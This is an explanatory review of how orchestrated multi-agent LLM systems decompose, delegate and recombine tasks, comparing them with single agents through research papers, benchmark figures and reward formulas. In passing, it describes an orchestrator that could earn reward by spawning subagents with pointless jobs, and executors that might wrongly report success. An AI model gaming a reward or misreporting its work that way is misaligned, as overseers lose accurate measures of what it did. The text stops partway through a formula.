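# How goal decomposition and delegation among multiple AI agents affect their autonomy and adaptability

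## What is an orchestrated system of AI agents, and how does it differ from a single agent?

In an orchestrated system of AI agents, one agent divides a goal into parts, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. Each agent is a program that uses a large language model, an AI model that reads and writes text. People use these systems to write software, research questions on the web and automate office work.

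Artificial intelligence researchers were already designing agents, and groups of agents that negotiate and share work, in the 1990s. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, traces that history and attributes the novelty of present systems to a language model's ability to split an instruction in ordinary words into steps and write the text or code for each one. Older agents could only choose from a fixed library of plans. By late 2026, orchestration is a standard product feature. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, note that users of two programming tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, switch it on with one sentence.

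### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, and the software around the model, called the harness, carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses the next action, and the loop ends when the model marks the task as done. The actions are calls to tools, which are functions such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. According to the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the harness allows a model to keep acting without a person stepping in. At each step, the model receives its context, the text that contains its instructions and the record of its work so far.

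*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) defines the loop formally. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which begins with the task. A decision function π, in practice the language model, turns the history into an action, αₜ = π(hₜ). The environment E returns an observation, oₜ = E(αₜ). The agent appends both to its history, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ), and starts again. The history grows with every step, and once it exceeds the model's limit, the system has to cut some of it.

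A single-agent system has one such loop. It remains a single-agent system even if the model uses many tools or criticises its own work, because all the planning and acting happens in one sequence. A multi-agent system has two or more loops, plus a topology (the pattern of who can send messages to whom) and a policy for combining the agents' outputs and deciding when to stop.

### One task, done by one agent and by a team

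*How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account Anthropic published in June 2025, gives the example of someone who wants the names of all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

A single agent searches for one company's board, opens a page, notes the names and moves on to the next company, while its context fills with the pages it has read. Anthropic's single agent searched slowly, one query after another, and did not find the answer.

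In the team version, the request goes to a lead agent, the orchestrator. The lead agent plans the work and saves the plan outside its context, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then starts several subagents and sends each one an objective, the form the answer should take, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the subtask. Each subagent runs its own loop in its own context. It searches, evaluates the results, refines the query, and then returns condensed findings. The lead agent merges the findings, and if it decides something is missing, it can start more subagents. Once the lead agent has enough information, a separate agent adds the citations.

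The team found the correct names, but it probably also read much more than a single agent would have. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. The example shows how the work flows, but not how much of the success came from dividing the task and how much from using more tokens.

The lead agent's message to a subagent matters a lot because the subagent does not share the lead agent's context. Anthropic's lead agent at first sent instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

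Products differ in how much they separate their agents. In Codex, as Lyu and colleagues describe it, a subagent has its own conversation but works on the same files as the other agents, and the main agent can send it more work after it reports. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, where the main agent edits files and runs commands itself and uses subagents mostly to search a large codebase or look into independent questions.

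### "AI agents" and "agentic AI"

Much writing on the subject uses the similar-sounding terms "AI agent" and "agentic AI" to distinguish one agent from many. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) explains the distinction in the most detail. It defines an AI agent as a single program that uses tools to perform a specific, well-defined task, such as sorting email or booking meetings, and agentic AI as a group of specialised agents that break a goal down, share out the parts and coordinate their work.

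They illustrate the difference with a house. A single AI agent, a smart thermostat, learns the residents' schedule and holds a set temperature. In the agentic system, separate agents handle the weather forecast, energy prices, daily schedules, security and backup power, and they exchange information. If hot weather is forecast, the energy agent can cool the house early on solar power, before electricity reaches its peak price.

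Sapkota and colleagues attribute more autonomy and adaptability to agentic AI than to AI agents. They rate an AI agent's autonomy as medium, because it uses tools on its own, and that of agentic AI as high, because it manages a whole process. They rate goal flexibility as low for AI agents and high for agentic AI, and describe planning as single-step for the former and multi-step for the latter. In their account, agentic AI also learns from outcomes and can replan when conditions change or part of the work fails.

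These ratings come from a literature review. The three authors searched seven academic databases and five AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, and based their comparison on the papers they found and on published frameworks such as AutoGen and ChatDev. They did not run experiments comparing single agents with teams of agents. "High" and "low" are their judgements of how the designs should behave, so the claims about autonomy and adaptability are best read as hypotheses.

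Some of their own examples don't fit the scheme well. Their notable example of an AI agent is Claude operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They describe it as building and testing software and taking on open-ended research, which is neither a narrow task nor a single-step plan. They also describe AutoGPT, an early program in which one model served as both planner and executor, as breaking high-level objectives into subtasks. A single agent can therefore decompose a goal, but delegation requires a second agent.

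The usage has nevertheless lasted. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a more recent review, still defines agentic AI as an ecosystem of agents under a central orchestrator. In *Mind The Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) find much the same definition in guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions.

Botti argues that a house full of cooperating device agents is a multi-agent system, a subject with decades of research behind it, and that a new label encourages engineers to solve old problems again. Osmond and Jego regard coordination among several agents as an advanced feature that only some agentic systems have. One model with tools and a loop can already send email or change a database without anyone confirming each step. Osmond and Jego worry that a legal rule reserving the word "agentic" for more elaborate designs would exempt simpler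 ones that carry the same risk.

### Two changes in one comparison

Comparing the thermostat with the house cannot isolate the effect of delegation, because the house differs in more than its number of agents. It also has a broader job and information that the thermostat lacks, including the forecast and the price of electricity. If the house copes better with a heatwave, we cannot tell which of these differences is responsible. A single agent with the same forecast, the same prices and control of every device might also cool the rooms early.

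Number and breadth can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Narrow task | Broad task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | A thermostat, or an assistant that books meetings | One agent that rebuilds an entire program from its documentation |
| A team | A code-review system with a separate agent for each check | A research system that plans its own searches and splits them among subagents |

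The taxonomy leaves out teams of agents with a narrow task, although such teams are practical. Anthropic describes a code-review system in which an orchestrator sends a proposed change to four specialist agents, which check it for security flaws, test coverage, style and fit with the existing architecture. The orchestrator then merges their findings into one review. The agents divide the labour, but the system does one job, and the list of checks is known before the work begins. Breadth is a matter of degree, so a reader could classify some of these examples differently.

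Other frameworks treat these variables separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade an agent separately on four dimensions, including autonomy and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that people call a system "more agentic" after at least four different changes: a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer-lived task, or access to an environment where actions have greater consequences. Each change can occur without the others, and none requires multiple agents.

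A formal argument also gives reason to doubt that the number of agents matters by itself. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) includes a proposition that one model can imitate a team of agents that all run on that same model. The model keeps a single conversation and, at each step, follows the instructions of whichever agent would have acted next. If it sees the same context and uses the same settings as the separate agents, it produces the same distribution of transcripts. Any advantage of a same-model team must then come from something that accompanies the extra agents, such as shorter separate contexts or a larger budget.

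Most experiments compare a team with a single agent that has a broad role. Kim and colleagues give their single agent the same prompts, tools and computing budget as the teams, on tasks that include financial analysis and software repair. Lyu and colleagues have one agent build a complete program. In their basic comparison, the team gets the same instructions plus one sentence allowing the main agent to delegate. Anthropic tested its team of research agents against a single agent that ran on the same model as the team's leader and was given the same questions.

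This comparison is the right one for isolating the effect of delegation, because the task stays the same while the number of agents changes. But it doesn't test the taxonomy as written. A team that does worse than a capable generalist may still be far more flexible than a thermostat, though the team's broader task might explain that advantage.

In *Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) conclude that multi-agent systems built on large foundation models, such as language models, adapt better than classical ones, which depend on hand-written rules or on training for a particular task. The gain comes from changing what the agents run on. Both kinds of system have several agents, so the comparison doesn't show whether several agents adapt better than one.

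### Autonomy, adaptability and robustness

Four properties need separate definitions, because a system can have one of them without the others.

System autonomy is how far the whole system works without human intervention, ranging from pausing often for approval to deciding and executing without asking. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) ties an agent's autonomy to how people configure it, not to the tools it has. In a set of extended runs, for example, Lyu and colleagues told a single agent that nobody would answer its questions and that it should decide and proceed. Both the single agent and the team of agents kept working until a budget of up to 20 hours of agent time ran out, so by this measure the single agent was as independent of people as the team.

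Component autonomy is how much discretion one agent inside the system has over its goals, methods and tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take autonomy to be the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they note that this direction may come from another AI system, so their definition also covers an agent directed by other agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise says that an agent's "user" can be another AI, so an agent in the middle of a chain both gives and receives instructions.

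How much discretion a subagent has depends heavily on the orchestrator's instructions. *Delegent* (2026), a design for cutting the cost of coding agents, lets the main agent delegate only investigation and checking. The main agent makes all code changes itself, asks for reports of at most 150 words and verifies any fact a fix depends on. The instructions were much looser in the extended runs of Lyu and colleagues, where the main agent was told to give each subagent its own module to build and test. Both teams of agents could run for hours without a person, but their subagents would still have very different amounts of freedom.

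Osmond and Jego reject degrees of autonomy. They define autonomy structurally, so a system either has it, because it runs in a loop with tools, or lacks it. This is a workable test for whether something is an agent, but studying delegation also requires distinguishing between agents that pass it, such as one that must ask permission before every purchase and one that need not.

Adaptability is the ability to keep pursuing the same goal after the task or the environment changes, and it does not require lasting learning. An agent that finds a website offline and looks for the data elsewhere has adapted, even if it tries the same offline website again the next day. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats learning and adaptation as one dimension, separate from autonomy. Sapkota and colleagues also combine the two when they say that agentic AI learns from outcomes.

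Robustness is the ability to keep working when part of the system fails, such as an agent, a tool or a message, whereas adaptability is the ability to adjust when the system's circumstances change. A team of agents may be good at revising its plans and still depend entirely on one member. Anthropic points out that an orchestrated system stops when its coordinator fails, while agents that work from a shared store of findings can continue if one of them fails.

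Anthropic's research system, as the company described it in 2025, has the four properties to different degrees. Its system autonomy is high because, after a user asks a question, it works through many rounds of searching without further help. The subagents have considerable component autonomy because they choose their own queries and judge their own results, though only within their assigned subtasks. The system's adaptability is uneven. Between rounds, the lead agent can change strategy and start new subagents, but during a round it cannot steer the ones already at work, and they cannot coordinate with one another, so a discovery by one cannot redirect the others until the next round. Robustness is weaker still in one respect, because the lead agent waits for every subagent in a batch, and a single slow search can hold up the whole system. Anthropic expected that running the agents asynchronously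 would ease this bottleneck but make it harder to combine results and stop errors from spreading between subagents.

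## How is a goal broken up, assigned and put back together?

Most orchestrated systems repeat the same cycle. The orchestrator interprets the goal, divides it into subtasks, and assigns each one to an agent with written instructions. The agents do the work, and another agent or a test program checks it. The orchestrator then combines the results and either stops or plans again. Systems differ in how much of the plan they fix in advance, which agents can exchange messages, and whether the orchestrator follows rules that engineers wrote or relies on what it learned in training.

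### The cycle, step by step

Suppose someone asks which of three cities has the lowest rents relative to wages. The orchestrator first has to interpret the question, because "rent" could mean the average across all tenants or the price of a new lease, and wages could be before or after tax. A poor choice affects every subtask.

Next, the orchestrator lists the subtasks and works out which depend on others. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents such a plan as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of boxes and arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point. Each box is a subtask for one agent, and an arrow means that one subtask needs the output of another. The rent question needs six searches, one for rent and one for wages in each city. No arrows connect the searches, so six agents could run them at once. Each city's ratio depends on two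 of the searches, and the final comparison depends on all three ratios.

A goal can usually be split in several ways, some of which separate the work more cleanly than others. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's run as a graph and look for "bridge edges", links whose removal would split the graph into two unconnected parts. Their method creates subagents only where it predicts a bridge and leaves tightly connected work to one agent.

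The orchestrator then needs an agent for each subtask. Some systems have a fixed set of agents. The prototype by He and colleagues has four, for code, mathematics, web search and commonsense questions. In other systems, the orchestrator creates and configures agents as it goes. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines each new subagent by its role, underlying model, tools and local context. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a delegation consists of a subgoal, selected context, tools and a budget that limits how much work the subagent may do.

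The agents run in parallel where the graph allows it. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes how this works in Claude Code, Codex and a third programming tool, Cursor. The main agent sends out subagents in waves, with zero or more waves per session, and each subagent has a restricted set of tools. In the rent example, the searches would form the first wave. The main agent could calculate the ratios itself, since delegating the arithmetic would take more effort than doing it.

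*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that checks work at two points. A local verifier reads each subagent's report before the main agent sees it and checks whether the report covers the assignment and has evidence behind it. A global verifier later examines the final answer, including its citations. A failed check at either point sends the work back. Both verifiers use the same model as the agents they check, with different instructions, so they may share some of the agents' blind spots. Anthropic adds that a verifier needs explicit criteria, because one told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives.

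Combining the results takes judgement too. If one subagent found rents for new leases and another found the average for all tenants, the orchestrator has to notice the mismatch from their short reports, without seeing the source pages. Information that one subagent finds and another needs must also pass through the orchestrator. Anthropic warns that important details often disappear after several such handoffs. This is one form of handoff loss, the accuracy lost when an agent's knowledge has to fit into a message.

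Finally, the orchestrator decides whether to stop. If the result is incomplete, the cycle starts again. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* (2026), for example, proposes milestones, plans a dependency graph, delegates the work and uses the outcomes to replan. Engineers can set a time limit, a maximum number of revisions, or a rule that work ends after several rounds with no new findings. Anthropic recommends a fallback for work that never passes its check, such as handing it to a person or returning the best attempt with caveats.

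### What a delegation message contains

Subagents see little beyond what the orchestrator sends them, so a goal alone is rarely enough. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) proposes delegating work as a "task unit", which combines a goal of limited scope with a responsible agent, an expected result and the conditions for accepting that result. The task unit also records the larger objective that the work serves and a supervising agent, which normally reviews the result and remains accountable for that objective.

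One of their case studies involves a database's buffer pool, the component that keeps recently used data in memory. A single agent wrote most of it but left an empty stub where the replacer should have been, the part that decides what to remove when memory is full. AutoSwarm gave the replacer, the core and the code that guards access to the data to different agents, and tested each part during integration. A task unit for the replacer might look like this:

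- Goal: write the replacer for the buffer pool, without changing the other parts.
- Responsible agent: the programming agent assigned to the replacer.
- Expected result: one working source file and a note of any limitations.
- Acceptance conditions: every required function exists, the replacer's tests pass, and the supervising agent approves.

Each unit moves through four states: ready, in progress, in review and done. The system accepts a result g only if the output and its evidence satisfy the written requirements, C(g), and the reviewer approves, R(g). Acceptance is therefore a(g) = C(g) ∧ R(g), where ∧ means "and". A unit that needs other results can start only after the system has accepted all of them, so a subagent that finishes with a poor result doesn't release the work that depends on it. If the requirements change, the earlier acceptance lapses and the reviewer has to look at the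 result again.

Li and colleagues tested these parts on Plancraft, a set of item-crafting problems from the game Minecraft. The full system solved 87 of 117 problems, and a single agent solved 71. When they replaced the detailed specifications with ordinary descriptions of the goal, the system solved 82. When they kept the specifications but removed the review, it solved 72, one more than the single agent.

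Each version ran only once, so a difference of five problems could easily be chance. The loss of 15 problems without review is less likely to be chance. But reviews and revisions require extra model calls, so some of their benefit may come from the extra computation.

A subagent's report matters as much as the instruction it receives. In Wu and colleagues' system, the main agent sends the subagent a bounded objective, the relevant evidence so far and any unresolved constraints. The subagent returns findings, citations and a statement of what remains uncertain.

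### Planning first, planning while acting, and splitting after a failure

An orchestrator can list every subtask before any agent starts. He et al. value this because a person can inspect and correct the plan before it runs. A full plan also shows which subtasks can run in parallel. The drawback is that the orchestrator has to guess how hard each subtask will be.

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated household in which an agent must put a clean mug on a desk. A plan made in advance might have three steps: find a mug, clean it and put it on the desk. Finding the mug could take one action or a search of every cupboard. If the agent gives up on that step, the whole plan fails.

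An agent that plans while acting follows the basic agent loop, so it doesn't commit to a plan in advance. But it has to track the whole plan implicitly while making each small decision, and long records of past actions can distract it.

ADaPT, a method by Prasad and colleagues, splits a task only after an agent fails at it. An executor first attempts the whole task. If it reports failure, a planner breaks the task into a few steps, typically three to five, and the procedure repeats on each step, up to a maximum depth. The planner also specifies whether all the steps must succeed, as in "clean the mug" *and* "put it on the desk", or only one, as in "look on the countertop" *or* "look in the cabinet".

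The comparison of the approaches used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on household tasks, online shopping and a crafting game. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Approach | Household | Shopping | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning while acting | 43.3 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| The same, with repeated attempts | 47.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Planning everything first | 43.3 | 17.0 | 27.0 |
| Splitting after failure | 71.6 | 44.0 | 52.0 |

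Retrying the whole task barely helped (second row), so ADaPT's advantage probably did not come just from having more chances. But GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, which can complete longer tasks before they need to split them, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

ADaPT also depends on the executor recognising its own failures. If the executor wrongly reports success, the planner never intervenes. Prasad and colleagues found that the executor's reports closely matched the true outcomes in their tests. Another drawback is that a failed first attempt takes time and, outside a simulation, could leave half-finished changes behind.

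In practice, systems mix these styles. For instance, Anthropic's lead agent writes a plan before it delegates, but can revise the plan after each batch of subagents reports.

### Older versions of the same ideas

Researchers worked on most of this cycle long before language models existed. In the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a program with a task to delegate announces it to other programs. Those that can do the work send bids, and the first program awards the contract to the best bidder. The winner can then split its task and announce the pieces in the same way. Current orchestrators mostly skip the bidding and assign work directly. When the subagents are copies of one model, bids would be of little help in choosing among them.

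Hierarchical task networks, which Kutluhan Erol and colleagues formalised in 1994, break a large task into smaller ones until they reach actions that a machine can carry out. Prasad and colleagues point out that such methods draw on domain knowledge, such as a library of handwritten plans. A language model can propose a breakdown for a task the library doesn't cover, but the breakdown isn't guaranteed to work.

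Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh developed a related idea, the "option", in 1999 for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. An option packages a course of behaviour so that a planner can treat it as a single choice. It specifies where the behaviour can start, how to act and when to stop. For example, "leave the building" might take hundreds of movements but count as one decision. Delegation looks similar from the orchestrator's side, because the orchestrator starts a subagent in one step and gets a result back many steps later.

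### Four topologies and what they cost

A plan specifies which subtasks depend on each other, while a topology specifies which agents can exchange messages. Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four team topologies.

In an independent team, the agents work separately and send their outputs to an aggregator, which joins the outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator exchanges messages with each agent, but the agents cannot contact each other. A decentralised team has no orchestrator. Every agent can message every other, and they debate for several rounds until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and allows some direct messages between agents.

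Their estimates of the number of model calls use n for the number of agents and k for the maximum number of steps each agent takes per round. The orchestrator runs r rounds, a debate has d rounds, and a hybrid team has p rounds of direct exchange. O(nk) means the number of calls grows in proportion to n times k.

| Topology | Model calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | O(k) | 10 |
| Independent | O(nk) + O(1) | 31 |
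| Centralised | O(rnk) + O(r) | 62 |
| Decentralised | O(dnk) + O(1) | 91 |
| Hybrid | O(rnk) + O(r) + O(p) | 63 |

The last column gives the number of calls for three agents with ten steps each, two orchestrator rounds, three debate rounds and one round of direct exchange, taking the formulas as exact counts. The hybrid figure is uncertain because Kim and colleagues also give a second formula, O((r + p)nk), which would make it 90 calls. A round of direct exchange adds about one call under the first formula, but another full round of work by every agent under the second.

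When agents work in parallel, the wait need not grow in proportion to the number of calls. The centralised team in the example makes 60 agent calls, but its three agents work at the same time, so the wait is closer to 20 steps plus the orchestrator's own. All 62 calls, including the orchestrator's two, are still billed.

Kim and colleagues capped the total number of steps in their experiments, so each team member had fewer steps than the single agent. Coordination overhead, the extra work compared with a single agent, was still 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised ones, 285% for centralised ones and 515% for hybrids. This extra work helps on some tasks but wastes steps on others.

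### How Anthropic's research system divides the work

Anthropic's June 2025 research system is a centralised team. Its lead agent was at first poor at judging how many subagents a question needed, and early versions started as many as 50 for simple queries.

Anthropic's engineers responded by writing rules for team size into the lead agent's instructions. A simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison may need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can use more than ten subagents with clearly separate responsibilities. The lead agent typically starts three to five subagents at once, and each can use three or more tools at the same time. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

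On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as its leader and Claude Sonnet 4 as its subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Sonnet 4 was the smaller model, so stronger subagents don't explain the gain. Anthropic published only the relative gain, which could reflect a rise from roughly 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

The budgets probably differed a lot too. Anthropic's multi-agent systems use 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, but Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) estimates that they use 3.75 times as many as a single agent. The second ratio is more relevant to deciding whether to delegate, because the alternative to a team is usually a single agent.

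Anthropic attributes most of the advantage to this extra token use. It analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. The analysis covers a different test from the one with the 90.2% gain, and it shows only a correlation. It still weakens the case for attributing the gain to the division of labour, since a single agent that used a similar number of tokens might have closed much of the gap.

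Anthropic argues that delegation helps because agents with separate contexts can together use more tokens than a single context can hold. The company also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice as many tokens did.

### From written rules to trained orchestrators

Team-size rules like Anthropic's compensate for the model's inability to judge how many agents a task needs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, predicted in August 2025 that such hand-written arrangements would gradually fall out of use as companies trained models to decide how many agents to start and how to divide the work.

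Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published a detailed example within six months. Its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the company trained an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The orchestrator attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores. The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

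The last term, r_perf, measures whether the system solved the task. On its own, it can lead to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself and never learns when delegation would help. The first term therefore rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Because the orchestrator could earn this reward by starting many subagents with pointless jobs, the middle term, r_finish, rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only success on the task is rewarded.

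Moonshot also limits "critical steps", a measure of how long the user has to wait. For each stage of the work, this measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator spends one step starting three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the team takes 53 steps in total but only 31 critical steps. Adding another short subtask would leave the critical steps at 31, but splitting the 30-step task equally between two subagents would reduce them to 16. The limit therefore encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly. But it ignores total computing, so a plan that finishes quickly can still use a lot of computing.

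Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports like web search results. Moonshot chose this design because a team can reach the right answer despite one bad report, or fail despite several good ones, so the final outcome is a poor measure of any one subagent's work.

The trained swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, while K2.5 as a single agent scored 60.6%. When the single agent discarded its accumulated history whenever its context became too full, it scored 74.9%, which cut the gap from almost 18 points to 3.5. Most of the swarm's apparent advantage on this test was therefore available without delegation. The budgets also differed. *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, notes that each subagent in the BrowseComp test could take up to 100 steps, on top of 15 for the orchestrator.

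The swarm also outscored the single agent on WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts, by 79.0% to 72.7%. It reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster, which is stronger evidence for parallel work than the BrowseComp comparison. On Moonshot's internal test it scored 58.3% against 41.6%, but the company had designed those tasks to reward splitting up the work. None of these comparisons includes an untrained orchestrator that follows good written instructions, so we can't tell from them how much the training itself contributed.

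Moonshot also deliberately made its training tasks hard to finish one step at a time, so the orchestrator's increasing delegation during training is weak evidence of how often delegation suits ordinary work. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the next version, K2.6, can direct up to 300 subagents through 4,000 steps, compared with 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5.

Wu and colleagues object to freezing the subagents because, if only the orchestrator learns, the subagents cannot adapt to the kinds of instructions it writes. Their method, LEAD-RL, trains both roles in one shared model and directly addresses the problem of credit. The system makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt gets a score A, which is positive if it did better than the average for that question and negative if it did worse. A separate judge, which is given the correct answer, then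 labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful.

A helpful report receives max(A, 0), so the system never penalises it for the team's failure, while a harmful one receives min(A, 0) and gets no credit for the team's success. Neutral reports and the main agent receive A unchanged. If the judge is less than 80% confident in a "helpful" or "harmful" label, the report counts as neutral.

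On BrowseComp, this raised accuracy by 2.49 percentage points and cut critical-path cost, a measure much like Moonshot's critical steps, by 24.5%, compared with a version in which all agents shared the team's score. The gain in accuracy is modest, but the comparison is cleaner than Moonshot's because both versions were teams that trained their subagents. Critical-path cost fell even though the reward contained no bonus for speed. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that more reliable reports leave the main agent with fewer searches to repeat.

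Other developers use different rewards. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) adds up four scores, for a correct answer, valid formatting, varied and parallel use of tools, and efficiency. The reward in *E³-Orch* combines task performance and cost with a score for whether the plan is complete enough to run. *DynaFlow* (2026) first trains the main agent to imitate a teacher model's successful delegations. After this stage, the agent still passed on information badly and made wrong judgements that steered its subagents towards wrong answers.

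*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides what an orchestrator must learn into five decisions: when to create a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. In a curated collection of 84 works, current to early May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. Zhang also identified K2.5 as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic document how Codex and Claude Code run parallel agents but do not publicly disclose whether they train the models to coordinate.

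## When should splitting a task help, in theory?

Theoretical arguments about whether an orchestrator should divide a task reach different conclusions, but they are compatible because they make different assumptions about how well an agent copes with a long context, what gets lost between agents, and whether extra attempts use limited resources. Two arguments from 2026 imply that a single agent should do at least as well as a team with the same information, while work from 2025 implies that a team's advantage should grow with the length of the task.

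### The case for keeping one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. For instance, a summary of a witness statement can omit clues about the crime but cannot contain any that the statement lacked.

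Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a team write from C and pass on. Since M depends on Y only through C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The same ordering holds for error rates. Suppose the last agent in a team has a good rule for getting from the messages to an answer. A single agent with access to C could write the same messages to itself and apply the same rule, so its lowest achievable error rate cannot be higher than the team's.

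This proof applies to the best possible predictor, which may be much better than any actual language model. It assumes what Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization", meaning the agent makes full use of everything in its context. The inequality also has no term for token budget, so the claim that single agents win at equal budgets rests on their experiments.

They tested a single agent and five kinds of team on multi-hop questions, which require chaining several facts together. The single agent and each team had the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the single agent and three of the teams over four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into ordered steps. The parallel team works on separate subtasks at once. The debaters each answer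 the whole question and then criticise each other.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, none of the systems could do much useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent had the highest average. But at 10,000 tokens, debate had almost caught up, while the two teams that divided the question were still about three to four points behind. We would expect this if dividing the question and passing on partial results lowers scores, since each debater sees the whole question.

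The sequential team's mistakes also suggest why it did worse than the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 of the harder questions that the team got wrong, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many names and other entities, which sometimes helped it find the right answer but more often led it away from the question's constraints.

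In one exception to this pattern, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% on the harder set at 5,000 tokens, while the single agent scored 41.9%. The budgets were upper limits that systems did not have to reach, and Tran and Kiela could only estimate how much the Gemini models had reasoned. They tested only text questions without tools, where contexts stay fairly short.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a more general result in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They compare a network of agents whose messages never loop back with a central decision maker that sees every outside signal the team receives, such as the request, the shared documents and the results of all tool calls. If the central decision maker uses those signals optimally, its expected loss is no higher than the team's. This is because the team's final action depends only on the signals and some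 randomness, so the central decision maker could always reproduce it.

Ao and colleagues also derive how much a handoff reduces the quality of the final prediction. Let Y be the answer, H the information the sender has, and M the message it writes. When a logarithmic score measures prediction quality, the loss is I(Y; H | M), the information about Y that is in H but not in M. These losses add up along a chain of agents.

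An extra agent can still help if it brings in new information, for example by running the code and reporting whether it works. A critic that only rereads the transcript cannot improve the best achievable result. But a single agent could also run the code itself. In one of their experiments, a lookup tool raised a single agent's accuracy on questions about invented entities from 24.3% to 82.7%.

Another of their experiments shows how much handoffs can reduce accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 200 multiple-choice questions with 90.7% accuracy on its own. In a relay, the first agent analysed the question without answering it, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. Accuracy fell to 43.5% with three agents and 22.5% with five, below the 25% expected from guessing.

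The size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary teams, because few engineers would build a system that hides the question from the agent answering it. A comparison of message formats is more informative. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent relay scored 58.1% when the agents wrote prose and 75.2% when they passed on four probabilities, one for each answer. The number of handoffs was the same, but the probabilities preserved more of what the final agent needed.

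### The case for a team

*On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task by its depth (the number of steps that must be done in sequence) and its width (the number of different skills each step requires). If an agent applies each skill correctly with probability q, it completes a step of width w with probability p = qʷ and a task of L steps with probability pᴸ.

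In their team, N agents attempt every step. If at least one of them gets it right, an aggregator picks the correct answer with probability r. The team's success rate is

{r · [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]}ᴸ

The definition printed in the paper applies r once to the whole task, but the proofs apply it at every step, as here.

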